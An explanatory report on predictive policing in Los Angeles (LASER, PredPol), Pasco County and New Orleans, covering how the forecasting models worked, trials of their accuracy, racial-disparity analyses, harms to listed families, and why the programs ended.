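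Besides violent-crime arrests, people received points for stops and gang labels, which usually leave officers more discretion than a murder arrest does. Police perceived 27% of the people they stopped in 2019 as Black, according to LAist's *Watchdog's Report Finds Racial Disparities In LAPD Traffic Stops* (2020). The LA Local reported that in 2020 the department ordered officers to stop sending photographs of suspected gang members to a state database because some had been sent with false information. A false gang label added five points to a person's LASER score, though nobody has shown how many listed people had false labels.

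Group totals also don't show who was chosen within each group. The racial makeup of a list could exactly match that of violent-crime arrests even if analysts had chosen white robbers and Black shoplifters. A better test would check whether people of different races with similar records of violence were equally likely to get a bulletin. That would have been very hard in Los Angeles, because the database did not record why an area had chosen someone.

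### Why the police ended it

The inspectors recommended written rules, no minimum number of names, a recorded reason for every selection, and a way for people to learn that they were listed and to appeal. They did not advise the police to abolish the program. The police were already drafting a version that would stop using gang membership and police contacts to select people. The coalition responded that the department should stop "legitimizing harmful predictive policing programs" by trying to reform them.

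In March 2019, the police still meant to bring the program back. On 5 April the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commission in a memo that officers would stop using the bulletins and focus instead on people on parole or recently released from jail. At a meeting on 9 April he said that the bulletins "did not bear the types of results" needed to continue, given the criticism and concerns about whether the scoring was fair, MyNewsLA reported.

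Moore still planned to rework the location programs, and Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the police would not suspend them in the meantime (Courthouse News, *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*). The next day, police leaders ended all of LASER, including its zones. Their spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, said that they wanted to reassess the data, which he told the Los Angeles Times was "inconsistent" (*LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019). The police kept using PredPol, although the inspectors could not establish its effect on crime either.

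The best evidence that the audit mattered is that the police changed their plan between March and April. They had worked on a revised list during the seven-month suspension, but dropped it within about four weeks of the audit's publication. The coalition had helped bring about both the suspension and the audit, though it wanted a different remedy from the one the inspectors proposed.

By September 2018 the police had spent all but about $400 of the federal grants, which may have made the decision easier. But no official gave that as a reason, and the Los Angeles police, unlike Chicago's, had the formula and their own analysts to apply it, so they might have been able to continue without the grants.

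## Did software that forecast crime locations work, and why did police drop it?

When the Los Angeles police scrapped Operation LASER in April 2019, they kept PredPol, which forecast where thieves would steal or break into cars. The software originated in their own department when William Bratton, as chief, sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles, to look for research that police could use. The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who had modelled how ancient people settled the Tibetan plateau. Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler developed a forecasting method with the city's burglary detectives and founded a company to sell it, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The National Science Foundation gave more than $1.7 million for the research, and investors put $3.7 million into the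 company between 2012 and 2014.

Researchers and reporters have tested PredPol in several ways, and the results suggest it predicted crime locations better than chance. Nobody has shown that it reduced crime more than a competent analyst using a map would have, and several police forces that paid for it hardly used it.

### A formula borrowed from earthquakes

PredPol estimated a crime rate for each 500-foot box on its map. The estimate had two parts: a steady background rate, and a temporary rise, or aftershock, following each new crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give this formula for a single box:

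λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the background rate. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each directly sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how fast that effect fades.

For example, a box might have a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about one every seven weeks. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, doubling it to 0.04. The addition falls by half after a week and is almost gone after a month.

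The software calculated μ, θ and ω from the past year's crimes. It started with guessed values, calculated how likely each crime was to be an aftershock of an earlier one, adjusted the values to fit, and repeated this until they stopped changing. Every morning it ranked the boxes, and officers received a map of the top 20.

The map changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes were also on the next day's map, and 62% were still there a month later. This suggests that the background rate, which mostly reflects where crime has clustered over the past year, mattered more than the aftershocks.

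### When patrols produce the data

The formula uses only crime records. If officers create those records while patrolling a box, the software can send them back mainly because they were there before. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this feedback loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a model simple enough to solve. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area, and every morning the officer draws a ball to decide where to go. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

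Suppose an officer's visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to B on 52% of days. But B gains crime records slightly faster, so the officer goes there more often, finds more crime and adds still more records. On those days, crime in A goes unrecorded. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on which records the police started with.

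The proof describes what happens in the very long run. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B will typically have only about two-thirds of the patrols after a million visits. The drift is faster when the areas differ more or when old records expire, as they did in PredPol. The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. The first should have received 57% of patrols, but the model eventually sent every patrol there.

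The loop is much weaker for a crime such as car theft, because owners report stolen cars whether or not an officer is nearby. With the same rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on victims' reports and officers' discoveries, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%. The first of the two Oakland neighbourhoods gets 60% instead of 57%. These figures assume that victims' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas, but surveys contradict this. When the team simulated PredPol's own model, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from victims.

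They also proposed that if police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10% in the second. The remaining records are then in proportion to the crime in each area.

By 2019 Los Angeles used PredPol only for car theft and theft from cars, so the feedback loop was probably weak there. But The Markup (2021) found four places where police used it to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. Police usually learn about drug crimes by looking for them, so these forecasts are the most susceptible to the loop. In one of the four places, Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug crime predictions. The police chief there did not recall being told to leave out certain types of crime.

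### What the developers' trial measured

The best-known evidence for PredPol comes from a trial its developers ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst drew a map of boxes where crime was forecast, the software produced another, and a random draw decided which one officers received. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days.

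The software was more accurate than the analyst. In Southwest, the researchers checked each map on days when officers were using the other one, so that patrols would not distort the result. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. Random boxes would have contained about 1%. The analyst may have been a weak comparison, since boxes based on a map of the last seven days' crimes would have contained 2.9%. Mohler and colleagues compared accuracy with maps of the last three and seven days, but a map of the past year would have been a harder test because the software's boxes moved so little.

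They also reported that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4%. They got this figure by fitting a line relating each division's daily crime count to the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the software's map, each extra minute was associated with 0.000978 fewer crimes. Officers averaged 31 minutes a day in each of 20 boxes, or 620 minutes in total, which works out to about 0.6 fewer crimes a day, or a little over four a week. That is about 7% of the 58 weekly crimes the model estimated would have occurred without these patrols.

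The 7.4% figure therefore compares an average amount of patrolling with none, not the software with the analysts. The analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5% drop, which could have been due to chance. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the data were not precise enough to conclude that the software's effect was larger than the analysts'. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of program reviews, describes the difference between the two kinds of patrol as statistically significant.

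Another problem with the estimate is that a random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with many emergency calls. Crime could therefore be higher on days when officers spent less time in the boxes, even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing the days directly avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference of a few percent, but they give little sign of one. The published totals for Southwest are not comparable because they leave out some of the analyst's shifts.

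Five of the paper's seven authors disclosed ties to the company, two as founders and three as advisers. Other researchers' trials of similar software have had less favourable results. According to the R Street Institute, a randomised trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In the Philadelphia experiment described earlier, Ratcliffe (2020) found a benefit for property crime from marked cars but not from the other responses. The boxes were so small, and had so few crimes, that any effect was hard to measure. Atlanta expanded PredPol citywide after crime fell by 8% and 9% in two pilot zones and rose elsewhere, but the zones were not chosen at random.

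In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two maps in the racial makeup of the people arrested. But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes when they had the software's map (208 versus 102 in Southwest). Arrests per reported crime did not rise, so the researchers attributed the increase to the software's choice of places with more crime.

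That is reasonable evidence that the software added little racial bias to what analysts were already producing but, as with LASER's list, it cannot show that the arrests were fair. The study covered burglary and car crime forecasts, and the researchers were pessimistic about using arrests or discretionary offenses as inputs.

### What officers did with the boxes in Los Angeles

By 2019 the whole department had access to PredPol, and the company provided it free. When the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General reviewed it alongside LASER, the inspectors could not work out how much time officers spent in the boxes.

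The police tracked the time officers spent in the boxes in two ways. Officers typed a code when they entered and left a box, and location devices in their cars recorded visits automatically. In the Devonshire area, the codes showed 3,877 hours in a year and the devices showed 901. In Harbor, the codes showed 9 hours and the devices 373. Officers who forgot to log in or out could explain part of the gap. The automatic system also had faults, including five recorded "visits" of more than ten hours when the officers' own logs put them elsewhere.

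The inspectors then looked at the automatic records for January 2019, which contained 24,247 visits. About 74% lasted less than a minute, and more than half less than 30 seconds. Most were probably cars driving through. The two locations with the most police time both contained police buildings.

The average visit lasted about 20 minutes in the developers' trial, but just over three minutes in January 2019. Officers recorded their own visits during the trial, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. Even if the 7.4% estimate was right, it applied to much longer patrols than those in Los Angeles six years later.

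The inspectors reached no conclusion on whether PredPol reduced crime. Recorded dosage rose 41% between 2017 and 2018 while vehicle crime fell 3%, but the two systems' figures differed so much that the inspectors had no reliable measure of the patrols. Short visits also limited the likely harm. The busiest locations were mostly shopping areas, busy junctions and police buildings, not homes.

### Eight million predictions on an open server

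The company did not publish its predictions, so outsiders could not check where it was sending police. A reporter for the news site Gizmodo found some of them through the Los Angeles police website. *Investigations and Tools*, from the non-profit newsroom The Markup, describes how he changed the web addresses and reached nearly eight million predictions without a password. Gizmodo and The Markup together analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021.

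Many residents had not heard of the program before this. Advocates in at least six cities did not know that their police used it, and the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used the program.

The reporters compared the predictions with census data on small neighbourhoods. In at least 84% of the jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for an area around a low-income housing complex. It made 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

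The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that people in the areas with more predictions were reporting more crimes. The Markup answered that crime reports are uneven, because white and wealthier victims are less likely to call the police. Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, thought this difference in reporting was far too small to explain the pattern. White victims were about 17% more likely than Black victims to leave a violent crime unreported, but Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be victims of one. He also pointed out that the reporters had compared predictions with who lived in a neighbourhood, not with how much crime it had.

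Singal is right that a racial disparity alone cannot show that the forecasts were wrong. But his national figures on violent crime can't show whether they were, because much of what PredPol forecast was property crime in particular cities. A better test would be whether, among neighbourhoods with similar amounts of crime, those with more Black or Latino residents got more predictions. That would require local victim surveys as well as police data.

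There was stronger evidence that the founders had expected the disparity. A 2018 study led by one of them calculated that in Indianapolis, the software would have directed two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white residents. The researchers found a way to even out the patrols, but it made the forecasts less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the change, because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not send the study to its police customers.

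It is less clear whether the predictions changed what police did. In the 11 jurisdictions that released arrest records, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Those areas already had high arrest rates, so the software was largely sending officers where they already went. Police in Elgin said they were often at the housing complex because of other programs.

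### One city's predictions against its crimes

The 2021 investigation did not test the accuracy of PredPol's predictions, which its critics considered a serious omission. Accuracy was hard to test because PredPol was sold on the idea that a visible patrol would prevent the predicted crime. If an officer visited a predicted location and nothing happened, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred a thief. Distinguishing between the two required data on which predictions police had ignored, and almost no department would provide it.

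Plainfield, New Jersey, did release that information. Its records showed so few visits to the boxes that the reporters first assumed the data were incomplete. Police officials then explained that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the recorded visits were coincidences. The city had accidentally run much the same test as the developers had in Los Angeles, where they checked a map that officers were not using.

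The software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Police cars had entered 129 of the predicted areas at the predicted time, which left 23,631 predictions to test. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 of these matched a crime of the predicted type.

The software made 5,766 predictions for robbery and aggravated assault, which it predicted together. Excluding 44 that police had visited, 32 of the remaining 5,722 predictions (about 0.6%) matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. Because some prediction boxes overlapped, those matches covered only 20 of the 139 reported crimes. For burglary, the software made 10,141 predictions and anticipated 8 of 116 crimes. The test favored the software, because The Markup enlarged each box to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise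 addresses.

Plainfield's match rate of 0.6% was low mostly because the software made so many predictions, 80 a day in a city of about 54,000 people. With 139 crimes and 5,722 predictions, even software that predicted every crime once would have been right only 2.4% of the time. In the developers' Los Angeles trial, where the software clearly beat the analyst, only about 1% of its boxes in Southwest contained a crime.

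A fairer measure compares the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes with the share of the city that the boxes covered. The reporters wrote that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but they did not publish a calculation of how well random guesses would have done. As a rough estimate, Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the size used in the test. About nine robbery and assault predictions were active at any moment, covering at most 2% of the city.

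| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Share of city covered at any moment | About 2% | About 3.4% |
| Crimes that random boxes would have caught | About 3 | About 4 |
| Crimes that the software caught | 20 | 8 |

By this estimate, the software predicted robbery and assault about seven times as well as chance. It predicted burglary, the crime its developers designed it for, about twice as well as chance, but the numbers are so small that this could be luck.

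Beating chance is still too low a standard, because any officer knows that some streets have more crime than others. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. To judge whether the software was worth paying for, a police chief would need to compare it with a map of last year's robberies, or with boxes drawn by a sergeant who knows the city, using the same number of boxes and the same hours. Nobody has published that comparison for Plainfield.

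The Plainfield data also cannot show whether patrols would have prevented crime, since hardly any took place. The data include only reported crimes and cover one small city over ten months. The company had told police in Elgin that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

### Why police forces cancelled

By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those said they had stopped using the software but were still paying for it. Most agencies did not answer the reporters' questions. Most of those that explained why they had left said the software was not worth the money or effort.

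| Place | Reason that officials gave | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Milpitas, California | "Time consuming and impractical", with no evidence that it significantly lowered crime | Hard to use, no clear benefit |
| Tracy, California | Not the program they had thought it was | Unspecified disappointment |
| Piscataway, New Jersey | A "useless tool" | No clear benefit |
| West Springfield, Massachusetts | It told them what they already knew, such as that a shopping plaza had shoplifters | Cost, lack of use |
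| Plainfield, New Jersey | They hardly used it and could have spent the money better | Cost, lack of use |
| Los Angeles | Budget constraints | Cost |
| Santa Cruz, California | Risk of racial bias | Harm |

Police departments often paid small sums for the software. Plainfield's contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. David Guarino, a police captain there, suggested the money would have been better spent on a summer mentoring program for children. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not know how the sergeant had achieved the success he described.

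Police in Elgin had also stopped using PredPol. Their chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 master's thesis that officers routinely questioned the software's predictions and thought they could make similar ones themselves. Her deputy, Adam Schuessler, later called the software "bias-by-proxy". Elgin was the only one of the 38 agencies to express concern about the racial disparities the reporters had found.

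The Los Angeles police stopped using the software in April 2020 and called it a financial decision, which is an incomplete explanation at best. A year earlier, the inspector general had reported that the company was not charging the department for the software, although a dashboard for tracking it had some indirect costs. The terms may have changed after that. But the police had also spent that year defending a program whose effect the inspector general could not establish, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition protested at commission meetings. A tight budget may have been an easier reason to give publicly.

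Santa Cruz is the clearest case of a decision based on harm. It was one of the first cities to try PredPol, in 2011, and in June 2020 its council became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. The council acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and supporters of the ban argued that the software would reinforce racial bias. The police chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended use of the software in 2017, so the ban only kept the city from resuming it.

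In the same year, more than 1,400 mathematicians signed an open letter that urged colleagues not to work with the police and singled out PredPol. The company moved away from forecasting. By 2022 it was offering the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated patrol predictions, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

In autumn 2023, *Wired* reported that the company, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, a larger police technology firm, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. The Markup published its Plainfield results about a week after the *Wired* report and more than four years after Plainfield's police stopped using the software.

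## What did reporters uncover in Florida and New Orleans that officials had not?

Journalists showed the public how predictive policing worked in Pasco County, Florida, and in New Orleans before any auditor, council or court had examined either program. In Pasco, sheriff's deputies spent years visiting the homes of people whom analysts expected to commit crimes. In New Orleans, police used free software from Palantir, the company whose search tools Los Angeles had used for LASER, to identify people who might shoot someone or be shot. The journalists could not force anyone to testify or to end the programs, and in Pasco doing so took a lawsuit that lasted almost four years.

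### How Pasco's sheriff chose people

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco, a county of roughly 500,000 people, in 2011. He said his deputies would find likely offenders and "take them out" before they committed a crime. McGrory and Bedi (2020) reported in *Pasco’s sheriff created a futuristic program to stop crime before it happens* on 3 September that his program had ensnared almost 1,000 people in five years. Their article opened a Tampa Bay Times series that won a Pulitzer Prize.

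Every three months, a computer scored people on their police records. They got points for each arrest, even if the charges were later dropped, and for being a suspect. The Tampa Bay Times found in the office's manual that missing a court date, violating probation or appearing in five or more police reports raised the score further. Reports counted even when they named the person as a witness or victim. If two people had identical arrests, the one who had also reported five burglaries could rank higher.

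The algorithm's score left much of the selection to human judgment. CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), a court filing by a Muslim civil rights group, puts the number of qualifying people at about 1,800 in one reporting period. Analysts reviewed them by hand and chose 100 "prolific offenders", or about one in 18. With the sheriff's commanders, they also picked "Top 5" offenders, whom they considered central to criminal networks. The manual gave no criteria for that choice.

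According to the petition, people on the list stayed in the program for at least two years. The Pasco County Sheriff's Office's *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023) confirms that written policy required at least one visit a month. Under those rules, someone who never offended again could expect at least 24 visits.

### Grades and abuse histories

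The office also kept a list of schoolchildren, which Bedi and McGrory (2020) described that November in *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*. The office combined the school district's data on grades, attendance and discipline with a state child-welfare database and its own files on matters such as custody disputes and running away. Its system rated children in 16 categories, on a scale from "on track" to "critical". A child could be rated "at risk" in one category for a single D on a report card, and in another for being a victim of abuse.

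The list included 420 students, about 1.4% of the more than 30,000 in the schools it covered. Far more students than that get a D, so a single bad grade was probably not enough to put a child on the list. The office refused to release the list, so outsiders could not check why children were on it.

The sheriff's office said that deputies stationed in schools used the list to offer mentoring, and that the list also identified children at risk of self-harm or abuse. But the only risk the manual mentioned, in five places, was that the children would become criminals. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, called the association between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said it could not support predictions about individuals.

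Kurt Browning, the superintendent of schools, had an agreement to share student data with the sheriff but did not know the data was being used this way. When a reporter told him, he said he did not find it concerning. Parents could not object because nobody had told them. A spokesman for the sheriff told Fox News in July 2021 that the schools initiative had shrunk months earlier.

### What deputies did to families

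Deputies logged more than 12,500 checks on listed people in about five years from September 2015. One 15-year-old became a target almost a year after his arrest for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. He already had a juvenile probation officer, but deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months. They also looked for him at his mother's workplace, a friend's house and his gym. On one visit, a deputy threatened to cite the boy's 19-year-old sister for missing house numbers unless she let them search for him.

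Breaking a county property rule on house numbers or long grass could bring a fine, and an unpaid fine could lead to an arrest warrant. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal on a team that pursued people on the list, told the Tampa Bay Times that deputies measured the grass with a tape measure if a family would not cooperate. He said his captain had ordered him to make the visits aggressive enough that people would want to move.

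Relatives could also end up in jail. Rodgers's team once saw a listed teenager through a window with a 17-year-old friend who was smoking a cigarette. The boys refused to come out, and the father, Robert Jones, would not make them. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers recalled. "So we arrested the dad." Jones was never convicted, but he moved his family into a motel and later out of the county.

### How the newspaper built its case

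The reporters began in late 2019 with requests under Florida's public records law. They obtained the manuals from 2016 and 2018, a sample of the analysts' daily email summaries and four of their presentations. In November, the sheriff's office estimated that it would need three hours to produce the list of names. By January it had sent nothing, and the reporters brought in the newspaper's lawyers. The newspaper eventually received 946 names and a log of the visits.

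The office would not reveal when it had added each person, so the reporters could not directly count those added as children. They matched the names against jail bookings, paid more than $2,500 for state criminal histories and excluded anyone arrested after turning 18. This left 88 people, and interviews identified seven more. These 95 people made up 10% of the list. That figure is a minimum because the method would usually have excluded someone listed at 15 and arrested again at 19.

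That share is only somewhat higher than the share of people arrested in Pasco who are under 18 (7.5%). The visits are better evidence of a focus on children. More than half of the 20 addresses that the dedicated teams visited most were home to middle or high school students on the list.

Several former deputies who talked to the reporters were suing the sheriff, and his office dismissed them as disgruntled, so the body-camera footage was especially valuable. In a 2016 recording, a serving deputy explained the policy to Tammy Heilman, the mother of a listed teenager, while driving her to jail. He said that if people in a household were committing crimes, the direction "from the top down" was to enforce "every single violation" against them.

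### The sheriff's defence

Nocco declined to be interviewed, but his office sent more than 30 pages of replies. The Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation* prints excerpts beside the newspaper's answers. The office credited the program with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. The reporters found similar falls in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions, and the office replied that many of those agencies used intelligence-led policing too. But four of the agencies told the newspaper they did not use algorithms to identify priority offenders. If property crime fell as much in those four jurisdictions without a scored list, Pasco's list probably did not cause its decline.

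The newspaper also found that violent crime per resident had risen 8% in Pasco while falling in the other seven jurisdictions. This is weaker evidence against the program, which was mainly meant to reduce property crime. Neither comparison shows whether people with high scores were more likely to offend.

The office accused the reporters of selection bias, since only seven people had told them about receiving or being threatened with property citations, out of about 12,000 checks. That compares people with visits, and the 946 people on the list averaged about 13 checks each. Around 200 addresses had more than ten. Still, the 24 families the reporters interviewed were not typical of the list, because the reporters had gone to many of the most-visited homes. Three parents in those families did not object to the checks, and two of the three were glad of the help.

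The office said the system removed "any opportunity for bias" because it considered only criminal history. But analysts chose one person in 18, and each arrest in those histories depended on police decisions. The reporters found no sign that the program disproportionately targeted any race in the county, which is overwhelmingly white. In 2021, CAIR Florida asked for demographic data without names so it could check this more closely. The office refused, calling the data active criminal intelligence, although it had already given the newspaper the names. A Florida appeal court later ruled that withholding records about the program had broken state law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case.

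The office also said it had built the scoring "in concert with the recommendations" of Jerry Ratcliffe, who ran the Philadelphia patrol experiment. Ratcliffe told the reporters that his involvement consisted of a two- or three-day training course in 2013.

### What the lawsuit added

The program was still running in July 2021, after reporters had exposed it, according to WUSF's *After Making Few Changes, Pasco Sheriff Continues Controversial Policing Tactics* (2021). Four residents had sued on 10 March 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. One plaintiff, Dalanea Taylor, had been on the list. The other three, Heilman, Jones and Darlene Deegan, were parents of people on it.

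Unlike a reporter, someone suing can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. In *Case Closed*, the institute's own account, Wilson (2024) quotes a deputy's email describing the aim as making people "move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his most significant accomplishment, and his supervisor praised him. The institute naturally picked the most damaging documents, but they support what Rodgers had told the newspaper, and the sheriff could not blame them on disgruntled former staff.

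Some of the evidence helped the sheriff. In the *Order* (2024), Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that deputies had often come to the plaintiffs' homes in response to calls about crime, including crimes that family members committed against each other. Deegan had once called them about her own son.

A sheriff's office is liable in this kind of case only if the violation resulted from official policy, or from a custom so widespread that it amounts to policy, so proving that some visits were abusive would not have been enough to win. Nocco's lawyers argued that no written policy told deputies how to behave on a visit, and that the plaintiffs were "cherry picking" from hundreds of encounters. Merryday agreed that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. He also rejected some claims, including Heilman's over two arrests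 that had ended in guilty pleas. He left for trial the question of whether the visits had become an unconstitutional custom.

Nocco argued that there was nothing left to forbid. His office said it had phased out the list and the visits "in 2021 and into 2022", and cited staff shortages and a new focus on fentanyl. Checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. The newspaper's total for the years before 2021 averages about 2,500 a year. If both counts cover the same kind of visit, most of the decline had happened by the end of 2021, after the exposé and during the first year of the lawsuit. That timing suggests outside pressure mattered, although Merryday warned against inferring a cause from the order of events.

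Judge Merryday was not convinced that the practice had ended for good. In January 2023, the office had started a program for "focused offenders", which had no scoring but still allowed some checks. Heilman swore that deputies came to check on her son after that. Because a sheriff can reverse his own policy at any time, the judge let the plaintiffs continue to seek an injunction, a court order forbidding the visits.

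### A settlement that both sides claimed

They settled in early December 2024, just before the trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) acknowledges that checks at the plaintiffs' homes, some at night, went beyond the ordinary permission to knock on someone's door, "directly and substantially interfered" with family relationships, and interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty. The four received $105,000 in total from a sheriffs' risk fund and had to cover their own legal fees.

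Nocco promised not to return to a "substantially similar" process of labelling people prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them or their families without suspicion. The federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

The settlement agreement comes close to conceding a constitutional violation, because its wording about family relationships matches the legal test that Merryday had applied. But it also records that the sheriff denies liability, and it concerns visits to four people's homes, not all 946 people on the list. The Institute for Justice therefore went somewhat too far when it announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. His office told FOX 13, in *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, that settling was "strictly a financial decision" because a trial could have cost millions, which is not quite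 right either.

The ban is also narrow. It applies to using the label together with repeated visits, and appears to leave the office free to score people for other purposes. The agreement does not mention the list of schoolchildren. A separate Justice Department settlement with the school district did not directly address the sheriff's program either, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

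### The software New Orleans got for free

In New Orleans, even the city council's leaders did not know that the predictive policing program existed. Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement on 23 February 2012 that gave the city free use of Palantir's software. Six years later, Ali Winston's article for the news site The Verge, which Type Investigations (2018) also published, revealed how the police had used the software.

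The software connected records that the police kept in separate databases, including gang files, ballistics, probation records, jail phone calls and field interview cards, along with social media posts. After a shooting, an analyst looked for people linked to the victim, for example because officers had once stopped them together, and judged who was most likely to be involved in the next shooting. Analysts did this for every shooting victim from 2011 to 2013 and listed about 3,900 people.

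The first version of Chicago's list also relied on people's associates, but it counted only shared arrests. A field interview card can record a stop that led to no arrest. Ronal Serpas, then the New Orleans police chief, had made the cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers filled in more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012. Some links in the network may therefore have reflected pressure to produce cards more than any real association.

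Police and social services used the list to choose people who were in custody or under court supervision, and called them to a meeting. Officials threatened them with full prosecution if they reoffended, and offered help with work and education. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 got a job at some point through the program, none finished a high school qualification and 50 were later detained. Officials pursued prosecutions more vigorously than they provided help, and 83 alleged gang members faced racketeering charges in 16 months.

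The council did not hear about any of this because the software was a gift, connected to the mayor's anti-violence campaign. The agreement never went through public procurement or appeared in the budget, and the council had no power to approve police contracts anyway. Council president Jason Williams and Susan Guidry, who chaired the criminal justice committee, learned of the partnership from The Verge.

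James Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir, praised the partnership on a California radio station in 2014, and the company mentioned it in a report on its charitable work. But none of the company's public presentations that Winston found gave details of forecasts about individuals.

### Nobody showed that the forecasts were accurate

Jeff Asher, who ran the analysis from 2013 to 2015, told a Palantir conference in 2014, "We can identify 30-40% of shooting victims." The article includes no independent test of that claim. The list was built from the shootings of 2011 to 2013, so if Asher was counting victims from those years, he was partly describing cases the analysts already knew about. Even if the figure was right for later shootings, it would not show how many of the 3,900 people were never involved in one.

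Murders fell in the first two years, and Carville linked the program to a drop of about a third. Serpas said the gains were already shrinking before he left in August 2014. Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel, of the University of Cincinnati, evaluated the wider strategy, and Corsaro found no statistically significant decline in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with the strategy's start. The two had also helped design the police gang database, but neither knew that it fed into Palantir's software, so they could not have tested the forecasts.

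Palantir still used New Orleans to sell its services. In 2014, one of its marketing executives cited "proven outcomes" there in an email to the Chicago police. The company hoped to sell them a similar system for $3 million, but they did not buy it.

In 2016, a New Orleans police analyst asked whether Palantir could help rank people by risk. Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at the company, advised against numerical scores, citing criticism of Chicago's list, and preferred to keep human analysts involved. This approach may have guarded against false precision, but human judgments are harder for outsiders to check than a formula.

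### How the contract ended

About two weeks after the article appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). The latest extension was due to expire on 21 February, about a week before the article was published. If it expired then, the article did not end the contract early, though it may have prevented another extension. Mayor Landrieu was also about to leave office.

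Defence lawyers in gang cases also told Winston they had never seen Palantir mentioned in the evidence prosecutors gave them. On 8 March, after the use of Palantir became public, a lawyer for Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering, challenged the conviction on those grounds. The district attorney's office said the software had played no role in the case. A judge later allowed subpoenas to the mayor and others for records on the software.

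| Event | Pasco County | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2011 by most accounts, 2013 in the court's order | Agreement signed on 23 February 2012 |
| Disclosure | Promoted by the sheriff from 2011, but explained in detail only in September 2020 | Late February 2018 |
| Diagnosis | Harm to families from September 2020, with internal documents and sworn testimony added by the lawsuit | No test of accuracy |
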